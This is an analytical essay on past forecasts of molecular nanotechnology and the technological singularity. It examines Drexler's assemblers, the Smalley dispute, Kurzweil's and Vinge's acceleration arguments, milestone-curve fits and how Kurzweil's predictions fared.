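In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold from its amino acid sequence, which was an obvious obstacle to designing new ones. Drexler answered that designing a fold is easier than predicting one. Evolution keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could have foreseen the shape, but an engineer can choose sequences whose folds are easy to predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10^1300 possible sequences, so even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, 10^600 would remain. This calculation shows that suitable proteins exist, but a random search would never find one, so the argument depends on rules of design, such as where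 to put charged and water-repelling groups. The general prediction problem was still unsolved in 1988, but in a postscript that year Drexler could point to alpha-4, a protein that chemists had designed from scratch. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which opens by observing that coal and diamonds, or cancer and healthy tissue, differ in how their atoms are arranged. Its central device is the *assembler*, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and controls where and when each reaction happens. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), Drexler calculated in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) that a production system of this type could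 double itself in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, a kilogram of such machinery would become a tonne after ten doublings, in a little over a day, while the world economy takes decades to double once. Anyone who accepted the figure had a clear reason to expect a transformation soon after the first working system.

Ray Kurzweil put these ideas into a dated sequence. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he mainly meant AI). He predicted that society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. Nanotechnology in its full form would lag about a decade behind, though its effects would be widespread by the mid to late 2020s. He called the order of the last two revolutions a chicken-and-egg question, because strong AI, meaning AI that exceeds human thinking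 ability, could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could supply better computers and microscopic robots to scan the brain in detail. He chose nanotechnology first, around 2025, with strong AI in 2029.

The four-year gap is small given how uncertain both dates were. Kurzweil's figures don't even establish which would come first, since a decade after 2020 is 2030, a year later than his date for strong AI.

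The philosopher David Pearce drew a narrower contrast, between drugs and changes to the genome. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would abolish suffering over the next thousand years or so. He expected long-acting mood-brightening drugs to arrive sooner and serve as a "stop-gap" until gene therapy could remove the causes, because the necessary changes to the human germ line (the DNA that parents pass on) were still some way off. In a later interview, *The Genomic Bodhisattva* (2010), he said that drugs could abolish pain altogether only if people medicated their children from birth, whereas germ-line therapy might provide a cure. Drugs also act faster, because an adult can take a new drug at once, while an edited embryo needs about twenty years to grow up.

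### The reasons for expecting it first

*Engines of Creation* opens with the most general reason for expecting synthesis to come first. Medicines, building materials and computer chips are all arrangements of atoms, so getting better at arranging atoms should improve all of them.

This shows that better synthesis would be useful almost everywhere, but not that anything else has to wait for it, because existing substances may be good enough. In 1981, Drexler wrote that his proposed capabilities "may not prove necessary" for any particular objective, but would be sufficient for an extraordinary range of them. Being sufficient would make synthesis powerful, but it has to come first only if it is necessary.

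Another reason is that molecules are small and have short descriptions. Drexler cited, among other achievements, an artificial chain of 34 amino acids that chemists had designed to interact with RNA and found to be active. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, the sequence contains about 147 bits, or 19 bytes. Nobody could specify a hospital or a transport system so briefly. A short description is easy to write and change, so a chemist can try thousands of variants. But a chemist cannot tell from the sequence alone what the molecule will do in a human body, which is usually what matters.

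A new molecule also doesn't need a new kind of factory. Bacteria already make proteins, and by 1981 genetic engineers had learned to give them new instructions. Ordinary laboratories make small molecules. This is a strong reason to expect drugs and proteins early, but it doesn't apply to assemblers, since no existing cell or laboratory can make one.

A drug also requires little social change. One patient can benefit from it without anyone reorganising work or rebuilding cities, although somebody still has to test, approve and pay for it.

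Finally, a drug can work before anyone understands why. Pearce describes how doctors at an American sanatorium gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients felt exceptionally happy, and the drug led to a new class of antidepressants. The discovery was accidental and required no theory of mind. But by Pearce's account, most antidepressants in use when he wrote only modestly outperformed a placebo. His larger programme depends on producing specific moods on demand, which chemists can't do without a theory of mood.

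### When one capability has to precede another

These reasons make it plausible that some new substances will come early. A stricter argument would be needed to show that they must. For any capability A, list everything it requires, and call the list R(A). Let t(A) be the date on which the last item on the list becomes available, and so the date on which A becomes possible. Then

if R(A) ⊆ R(B), then t(A) ≤ t(B).

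If B requires everything that A requires, A becomes possible no later than B, because the latest date in part of a list can't be later than the latest date in the whole list. Suppose A needs two things, which arrive in 1990 and 2005, and B needs both of those and a third, which arrives in 2020. A becomes possible in 2005 and B in 2020. If the third arrived in 1980 instead, both would become possible in 2005.

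The table applies the rule with a new drug as A and three more ambitious capabilities as B.

| Requirement | New drug | Repair devices inside the body | Copying a brain into a computer | Automating office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules with the wanted effect | Yes | Yes | Depends on method | No |
| Making them to specification | Yes | Yes | Depends on method | No |
| Showing that they are safe and work in living people | Yes | Yes | Depends on method | No |
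| Assembling molecules into machines | No | Yes | Depends on method | No |
| Scanning a brain and knowing which details matter | No | No | Yes | No |
| Enough computing power | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software that can do the work, and employers who will use it | No | No | No | Yes |

The requirements for making a new substance are a subset of those for making a repair device. A machine that works inside a patient has to be made of suitable molecules, and doctors have to know that those molecules won't harm the patient. Engineers also have to be able to build and steer the machine.

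Copying a brain is an arguable case, because it could be done in several ways. Kurzweil imagined microscopic robots scanning the brain, and if they did so in a living person, they would have to meet every requirement in the drug column. In 1981, Drexler had proposed using molecular devices to take apart frozen tissue layer by layer and record its structure. Applied to a frozen brain, that method would need advanced synthesis but no proof that anything is safe in living people. A third method might cut a preserved brain into slices and photograph them, using chemicals that laboratories already have. B becomes possible as soon as any one of its methods does, so A is certain to precede B only if every method for B includes what A requires.

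Automating office work fails the test because a program that drafts contracts or answers customers needs computers, data and software, and no new drug or protein. Its computers contain highly refined silicon, which is a product of synthesis, but manufacturers already know how to make it. The ordering claim is about new capabilities in synthesis, and the program needs none of these unless existing chips prove inadequate. Kurzweil placed nanotechnology before AI on the grounds that molecular devices would make AI easier to build, but that order doesn't follow if engineers can build AI without them.

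Even for repair devices, the rule proves less than it seems to. Chemists had been making new drugs for decades before anyone proposed repair devices, so the order was already known. To produce a forecast, the rule needs A to be something that doesn't yet exist, such as the ability to make a drug on demand for any disease. But the subset relation becomes less certain as A becomes more ambitious, because repair devices need only some suitable molecules and may not require such a general ability.

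The ordering claim is appealing largely because it treats "upstream", "easier" and "earlier" as if they meant the same thing. "Upstream" refers to what depends on what, "easier" to effort, and "earlier" to dates. Placing atoms is upstream of chemistry in Feynman's sense, since every molecule is an arrangement of atoms, yet chemists made molecules for well over a century before anyone could move a single atom. Designing a protein fold was easier than predicting natural ones in general, and it was done first. But an easy task can remain undone for years if nobody pays for it. Drexler and two co-authors accepted this in Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a 1991 book, where they wrote that the timing of nanotechnology would depend on what people chose to do with their time and resources.

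Making a new substance means designing it, producing it, and showing that it does what it should. For a drug, the last step is often the *bottleneck*, the slow step that limits the whole process because it doesn't speed up when the others do. A drug meant to prevent a disease over ten years needs a ten-year trial, unless doctors accept an earlier sign such as a blood test result. For an assembler, the difficulty is production, because engineers can model its parts on a computer but lack the tools to build them. Faster design would therefore help with both, but each would still take longer than progress in design alone suggests.

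### Drexler and Smalley

A public dispute over whether assemblers are possible began in 2001, when Richard Smalley wrote an article for Scientific American, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Smalley was a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He wrote that the world would "never" see robots of the kind Drexler imagined.

Smalley pointed out that an atom's bonds depend on the exact positions of all the atoms around it. A robot that inserts one atom must therefore control the neighbours too, and he supposed that it would need an arm for each. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so they can't all fit into the reaction space, which is only about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom being moved will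 often bond to the arm and fail to come off in the right place.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which the chemists' magazine C&EN printed in full with three further letters in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He wrote that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. He said that since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules rather than single atoms, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the 1981 paper confirms this. Smalley's reading had some basis, though, because the first chapter of *Engines of Creation* opens with a biotechnologist's hope that molecular engineering would "structure matter atom by atom".

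Smalley then agreed that an assembler that works like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water and so can't build anything that is unstable in water. Living things make an enormous variety of materials, he noted, but no steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals. He argued that an assembler that works without water would need a type of chemistry that nobody had discovered, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

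Drexler answered that the mature system would be a desktop factory with no enzymes, in which conveyors carry molecules and other devices press them together in the right position. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid, and many of the collisions produce something unwanted. A machine that keeps molecules apart until they are meant to react would prevent most of those side reactions. It would not need a separate finger to hold each atom, because the atoms stay bonded to the rest of their molecule. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can choose another reaction or aim for another product.

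Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but most of the time not the desired one, because the molecules have to follow one particular path among a great many and a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion. He thought the reactions that would work reliably were bound to make "a very, very short list", and that anything better would need a tool much like an enzyme, which brought back the problem of water. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

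The letters are bad-tempered, but they raise a question that experiments could answer, which is how many useful reactions a machine can carry out reliably when it controls mainly the position of the molecules. Drexler's factory is an engineering problem if the number is large, but it can make very little if the number is tiny. Neither man had the evidence to settle this. Drexler did have an answer to the objection about water, as he had acknowledged that limit in his 1981 paper and proposed second-generation machines to escape it. The difficulty is getting from the first generation to the second. The physicist Richard Jones, who favoured starting with soft biological materials, told GiveWell that he doubted such systems could produce the hard ones.

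Smalley's objections do not apply to drugs and proteins. He accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry and called the diversity of what biology can build wondrous. If he was right, making new substances could still come first, but it would fall well short of a general manufacturing technology. Most of the claim that everything else depends on synthesis would then fail, because this kind of chemistry could not produce metals or electronics.

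### The 2006 review

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review requested by the US Congress, concluded that molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and moderately complex devices. For more complex products, the reviewers saw errors as a problem, because self-assembling molecules cannot correct them. The chance of a perfect object is (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error at each part and n is the number of parts. If e is one in a million, an object of a million parts comes out perfect 37% of the time, and an object of ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts.

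Drexler had anticipated this in 1981. If a system inspects its work and rejects bad parts, the final error rate is roughly the original rate multiplied by the share of errors that inspection misses. If inspection misses one error in a thousand, the rate in the example falls to one in a billion, and 99% of the ten-million-part objects are perfect. Cells do something similar when they copy DNA, and Drexler cited an error rate of about one in 10^11 for some organisms. The principle is sound, but an artificial assembler would need its own means of inspection, which nobody had built.

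The committee declined to rule either way on the full proposal. It found no experimental demonstrations of many of the key ideas, and concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of the proposed systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel and with studies of space elevators. The comparison with Tsiolkovsky is generous, but the first satellite was launched 54 years after his paper, which shows that someone can be right about what physics allows without helping to predict when it will happen.

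The committee did report some control over single atoms and bonds. In 2000 a group used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can sense and move individual atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, so Smalley's list was not empty. Others had removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and researchers in Australia had used that technique to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. The committee thought these slow, difficult experiments were very far from a factory, and recommended funding more experiments.

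Kurzweil observed that the smallest features of manufactured devices were shrinking by a factor of four per decade, or halving every five years, and inferred that most electronics and many mechanical technologies would be below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. The committee used the same rate but asked when manufactured features would reach the size of atoms. Eight halvings would take the 90-nanometre features of the chips of the day to about 0.35 nanometres, which put the date about 40 years away, in the mid-2040s. The same trend gave dates some twenty years apart because the forecasters chose different thresholds. Kurzweil's threshold was also the wrong one for his purpose, because feature size does not measure progress towards assemblers. Electronics had already passed 100 nanometres without bringing them any closer, and he acknowledged that the essential step, structures that can build similar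 structures, was still missing.

### The dates and what was built

Advocates were often less definite about dates than their reputation suggests. Feynman placed control of single atoms in "the great future". In their 1991 book, Drexler and his co-authors called the timetable unpredictable and asked whether it would be ten years, fifty or a hundred. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) wrote that both scientists and policymakers were divided over whether it was feasible in the foreseeable future.

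Kurzweil's definite forecast for 2025 failed, as that year passed without an assembler or a desktop nanofactory. A forecast from 2015 is harder to judge because it was conditional. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, told GiveWell that a form of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other specialists GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer.

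Neither of Drexler and Phoenix's conditions held at the time. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but had no focused programme for molecular manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to it, had an income of $2,194 in 2013. Drexler attributed the slow progress to the lack of agreement, and Jones to the difficulty of the science. The missing investment means the forecast was never properly tested. It also counts against any argument that a technology will arrive early because it would be so valuable, since few funders acted on that value.

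Chemists came closer to Feynman's guess about them than to building the assembler. They made molecular motors, and even a molecular "car", by joining organic compounds piece by piece. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes Drexler in 2022 as saying that the field was still building tools to build the tools that would build further tools. Protein design, the first step on his 1981 path, advanced much further than the rest. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler complains that most people forgot that path after researchers working on ordinary nanomaterials took over the word "nanotechnology". His title also puts AI before the nanotechnology it makes possible, the reverse of Kurzweil's 2006 order.

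## 1983 to 2020: the shrinking gaps between milestones

Vernor Vinge had put machine intelligence first since 1983. In that year's January issue of the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which history would reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The passage appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*. Vinge was writing partly as a novelist, and thought the prospect already troubled science-fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his shorter work, he called the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

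Vinge gave the full argument ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he reasoned that computer hardware had improved steadily for decades and would match the human brain if the trend continued. The software would take longer, with many false starts. But once people could build a machine equal to themselves, they could soon build a better one, which would speed up all research, including the design of its own successor. Computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain might lead to the same result.

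Vinge expected the gaps between great changes to shrink because each new kind of inventor works faster than the last. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows. People can try out a plan in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials even faster would shorten the gaps again. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only more technical riches than society would ever properly absorb.

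Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. In 1965, for example, the statistician I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent machine" was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge's paper also gives a tighter forecast, "within thirty years". No machine had surpassed people in general when that deadline passed in 2023, but the wider window has four years left.

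The window depended on how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed widely. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. With an 18-month doubling time, a factor of a thousand takes 15 years and a factor of ten billion takes 50, so parity would come in 2007 or 2042. Vinge thought that if the most pessimistic group was right, the singularity might never happen, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware and the curve would flatten in the early 2000s.

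### The law of accelerating returns

Vinge assumed that technology was accelerating and measured the acceleration only in hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) tried to show that everything had been accelerating since life began. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argued that in both, each stage produces better methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster.

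In his account, when one technology nears the top of its S-curve, a new approach, which he called a paradigm, replaces it and starts another S-curve with a higher ceiling. In computing he counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth.

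S-curves don't automatically add up to an exponential, however. Suppose a new paradigm replaces the old one every twenty years and raises the performance ceiling tenfold. Performance then grows by an average of 12% a year. If the next paradigm takes forty years to arrive, average growth over that period falls to 6%. The sum is exponential only if new paradigms keep arriving at regular intervals and raising the ceiling by a similar factor. Kurzweil argued that they would, because each generation of technology supplies better tools for designing the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets supply new options. These are reasons to expect successors, but not to expect them at any particular time. His evidence on timing was four transitions between computing paradigms.

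He also claimed that the growth rate itself rises. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained this with a small model. Let V be the power of a computer of a given price, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount that people spend on computing. If V is proportional to W, and knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing done, then

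dW/dt = cNW,

where c is a constant. With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially too, so does the growth rate of W, and the result is a double exponential. (The formula printed at the end of his derivation simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The formula he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.) The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder to make, c falls and the acceleration can disappear.

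Kurzweil's best example of the practical value of thinking this way is the human genome project. He recalls biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could finish it in fifteen years, since a year's work had just covered one ten-thousandth of the genome. If the yearly output doubles, though, the total reaches 10% after ten years and 100% during the fourteenth. The sceptics would have felt vindicated for most of that time, but the project finished on schedule. Unlike progress in general, the project had a fixed amount of work and a unit to measure it in, DNA letters.

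### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil wrote that the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people change their basic technical approaches, was doubling every decade. He concluded that overall progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

The total depends on which rate one assigns to each decade. The first decade starts at one year of progress per calendar year and ends at two. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10 + 20 + 40 and so on up to 5,120. Counting at the closing rate doubles every term. Letting the rate rise smoothly requires an integral,

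∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2) × 1,023 ≈ 14,760.

| Rate used | 2000s | 2010s | 2090s | Whole 21st century | Whole 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 10 | 20 | 5,120 | 10,230 | 10.0 |
| Smooth | 14.4 | 28.9 | 7,387 | 14,760 | 14.4 |
| Closing | 20 | 40 | 10,240 | 20,460 | 20.0 |

Kurzweil evidently used the closing rate, which counts each decade at the rate of progress reached by its end. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005), he said the next 90 years would bring 10,000 years of progress and the next 100 would bring 20,000. Only the closing-rate sum gives both figures, and it also gives his estimate of twenty years of progress for the twentieth century. He also said the next twenty years of progress would take fourteen calendar years, but they would take ten at closing rates and twelve and a half on a smooth curve.

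The choice of method changes the total by a factor of two, which hardly matters for a claim that Kurzweil worded as "on the order of". The ratio between the centuries is 1,024 by every method, because ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024. His statement that the twenty-first century would bring a thousand times more change than the twentieth is therefore only a consequence of the assumption that the rate doubles every decade.

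Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* tests that assumption by applying it to the past. A ten-year doubling means growth of 7% a year, and on such a curve the latest decade always equals everything before it. People would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between a million BC and 1992. The post calls this plainly wrong, and most historians would agree. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, as he also held, which would make the past count for more. His 2001 essay is consistent with this, since it valued the twentieth century at 25 years instead of 20. But he would then need evidence of how the rate changed over the long run.

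### The countdown chart

For that evidence he used a *milestone series*, a dated list of turning points. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line across the whole chart.

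Kurzweil knew readers might suspect him of choosing convenient events, so he added a chart of events from fifteen lists by other sources, including Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The events on these lists formed the same line, though a thicker one. Another chart used the work of Theodore Modis, who had merged similar events from the lists into 28 "canonical milestones". These run from the Big Bang through the first mammals, the first stone tools, agriculture and the steam engine to the internet and the sequencing of the genome.

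Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, had made his own list at about the same time. It has nineteen turning points, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, plus a twentieth, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He inverted the gaps between events to get rates, so a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 events a year.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied Panov's inversion to Modis's milestones, without the Big Bang, and fitted a curve:

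y = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the date. This is a hyperbola. Two hundred years before 2029 the rate is about one milestone a century, two thousand years before it is one a millennium, and two billion years before it is one per billion years. Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, repeated the work in an updated version, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, which also covers Panov's list. There the constant came out at 1.886 and the singularity date at 2027. Both curves accounted for 99.9% of the variation.

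Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential even though he printed a hyperbola a few pages later to explain what a mathematical singularity is. The mistake matters for Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. On the fitted curve, the rate of milestones rose from one every 63 years in 1900 to one every 14 years in 2000, about a 4.4-fold increase. Doubling every decade would have raised it about a thousandfold. The hyperbola puts the twentieth century's progress at 43 years at the 2000 rate, rather than 20 or 25. Kurzweil's chart is therefore inconsistent, at least for the twentieth century, with the rule he used to calculate progress in the twenty-first.

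### What the curves imply for the years since 2000

On Korotayev's hyperbola, the gap after each milestone is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054. Starting from Modis's last milestone, which he dated to 1995, the curve puts the next ones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029.

Korotayev reads the singularity date as a sign that acceleration is ending, rather than that milestones will pile up. He expects the pace of change to slow systematically over the long term. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of curve as the milestones, with almost the same singularity date, and stopped following it in the early 1970s. He thinks the two are linked because more people means more inventors, and he reports a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of milestones in Panov's series. Any two hyperbolas with nearly the same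 singularity date will correlate almost perfectly, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. But the idea that more people means more inventors is reasonable, and if it is right, slower population growth should slow the milestones too.

Most people who had compiled such series thought the acceleration was ending. Panov applied a different method to his own list, found a singularity date of 2004, and went on to study the slowdown of science and technology. His date and Korotayev's differ by 23 years, although they used almost the same data. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, calculated a date of 1981 from his own series.

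Modis preferred a logistic, the standard S-curve, and according to Korotayev placed its midpoint, where change is fastest, around 2000. A logistic is symmetrical, so the gaps between milestones after the midpoint should mirror those before it. Reflecting Modis's milestones of 1950 and 1900 around the year 2000 gives roughly 2050 and 2100. On his curve, the early twenty-first century should therefore be fairly quiet, with the next great milestone still decades away, whereas on the hyperbola four such milestones have already passed.

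Nobody can properly judge which curve has forecast better, because neither specifies what counts as a milestone. A supporter of the hyperbola could cite CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and AI language models in the early 2020s. A supporter of the logistic could reply that these continue the last entry in Modis's list, which already combines the internet with the genome. Each entry in that list counts as much as the origin of multicellular life. The forecast would be testable only if someone had written down in 2000 what would qualify as a milestone.

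### How a list can accelerate by itself

A more basic problem is that a list can produce the same curve even if nothing accelerated. If one important event has happened every year for as long as anyone can tell, a chronicler who can't keep them all might record one for each doubling of age, from 128 years ago, 256, 512 and so on. The gaps between the recorded events would then shrink toward the present.

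| Age of entry, in years | Years to the next entry | Events left out in between | Apparent events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,047 | 1/2,048 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1/1,024 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 511 | 1/512 |
| 512 | 256 | 255 | 1/256 |
| 256 | 128 | 127 | 1/128 |

The true rate was one a year throughout, but the apparent rate is exactly 2 divided by the age of the entry. This list would form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's chart and a hyperbola with a constant of 2 in Korotayev's analysis. Korotayev found constants of 2.054 for Modis's list and 1.886 for Panov's.

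The same result follows whenever entries become scarcer in proportion to their age. Old rocks and documents are scarcer than recent ones. People also select the events that led to themselves. Modis's milestones between 55 million and 5 million years ago are the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutan and the split between chimpanzees and humans. The orangutan is on the list because it is our relative. Branches of a family tree naturally get closer together in time as one follows them towards a single living species.

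A fit of 99.9% doesn't rule this out. The gaps in Modis's list range from 45 years to 6 billion years, and the fit uses their logarithms, so a 20% error in a typical gap barely affects it. The same number of dates scattered at random, with each doubling of age equally likely to receive one, would typically still give a fit of about 96%. The higher fit shows that Modis's milestones are spaced more evenly than chance would space them, but merging neighbouring events into clusters has that effect, because it removes the shortest gaps.

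The singularity date is much less certain than the fit suggests. Moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to an entry that is 11,000 years old, so the last few gaps determine the date almost entirely. With Korotayev's constant, the gap after the industrial revolution implies a singularity in 2032, the gap after 1900 implies 2003, and the gap after 1950 implies 2042. The gap after the Greek city-states implies 1611, and the next one, after the fall of Rome, implies 2411.

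Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, found a pattern of shrinking gaps between milestones before he suggested why it might be an illusion. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* starts with computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623. Charles Babbage's programmable design came about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working programmable machines a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990, after another half century. If the intervals keep halving, the next revolution should have come in 2015 and the series should converge around 2040.

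He then extended the pattern to all of human history, counting back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date. The bow and arrow came at 256 lifetimes, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, classical Greece at 32 and printing in China at 16. The series continues through the industrial revolutions to personal computers and the Web at half a lifetime. He allowed for an error of about 10% in each date.

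Schmidhuber advised readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence, which might have led him to notice patterns that fit and ignore others. He also imagined a historian making a similar list in 1525. Printing reached the West around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, to 12 years, 6, 3 and so on, history would have converged in 1540.

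His explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies through their history books, give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they lie. For example, the period from four to eight lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period from two to four. Few events from the distant past are therefore remembered, and those that are lie far apart. The chronicler in the table follows exactly this rule.

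If memory produces the pattern, later authors should predict later dates. The few cases available fit this. The imaginary historian of 1525 gets 1540, and Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921. Lists compiled in the early 2000s give 2004, 2027, 2029 and 2040. But an author who measures a real acceleration would also tend to find a date in the near future, since people notice a hyperbola most easily once it is steep. A better test would be to collect lists of great events written in 1700 or 1800 and fit each one separately.

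Kurzweil answered the charge that the milestones were selected to fit the trend by pointing out that fifteen lists agree. The lists are not all independent, since two are by Modis, who drew on the others. Korotayev makes a stronger argument from the agreement between Modis's series and Panov's. The two researchers worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Modis used works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and 9 more were Russian translations. Korotayev had doubted both series because he disagreed with many of their dates and choices of event, but their nearly identical curves persuaded him that the acceleration was real.

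Using different sources protects against one author's errors, but not against a bias that all the authors share. Russian and American geologists study the same rock record, which gets sparser with age, and historians everywhere know more about the last century than about the tenth. Differences between the two lists also favour the sceptics. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and Korotayev finds only a weak correspondence between them. If history contained definite turning points, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. Modis and Panov agreed on the spacing despite disagreeing on the events, as one would expect if much of the spacing came from the compilers.

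Some of the slope in the milestone charts probably reflects real acceleration. World population grew at an accelerating pace for millennia, and demographers can estimate past populations without deciding which events were important. But a milestone series can't show how much change has accelerated, because the same straight line appears with strong acceleration and with none. Measuring the acceleration requires a quantity that doesn't depend on what people remember.

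### Kurzweil's forecasts against the record

Kurzweil's defenders often point to his forecasting record instead of his charts. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later had volunteers grade the 2009 predictions, and they judged a little over 40% true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, volunteers rated more than half false.

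Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "computers will disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write displays onto our retinas. A lenient grader could give credit for the small computers inside phones and for laboratory prototypes of such displays, while a strict one would mark the forecast wrong because people in 2009 still looked at screens. Some of his other forecasts are easier to check.

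| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one brain | 2001 | 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| A drug lets people eat freely without gaining weight | 2005 | 2010–2015 | No such drug; later weight-loss drugs work mainly by reducing appetite |
| Computers read documents and understand them | 2001 | 2020 at the latest | Roughly right, depending on what counts as understanding |
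| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | 2001 | about 2023 | Short by a factor of roughly fifty, even for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI |
| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works | 2005 | about 2025 | Not close |

Kurzweil did well on supercomputers, where a three-year error over a decade is small, and on reading, where many experts in 2001 would have thought his forecast far too optimistic. He did badly on medicine and neuroscience, where progress depends on trials and on understanding living things, although his law was supposed to cover both kinds of field. The drug forecast directly pitted the two ways of thinking against each other. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had predicted such a drug within fifty years. Kurzweil said five to ten, because researchers had already achieved the effect in mice.

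The failed brain forecast matters for Kurzweil's account of how AI would arrive, because he thought the most compelling route to intelligent software was to scan the brain and copy its design. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review by a group that studies AI forecasts, he expected the software to arrive in time because brain scans and brain models were improving exponentially. Engineers instead got machines to read and write by training neural networks on enormous quantities of text. Kurzweil had also raised that possibility in 2001, when he imagined computers reading all of the world's literature. He was therefore partly right about the outcome, but his main argument for the timing was based on progress in brain scanning and modeling.

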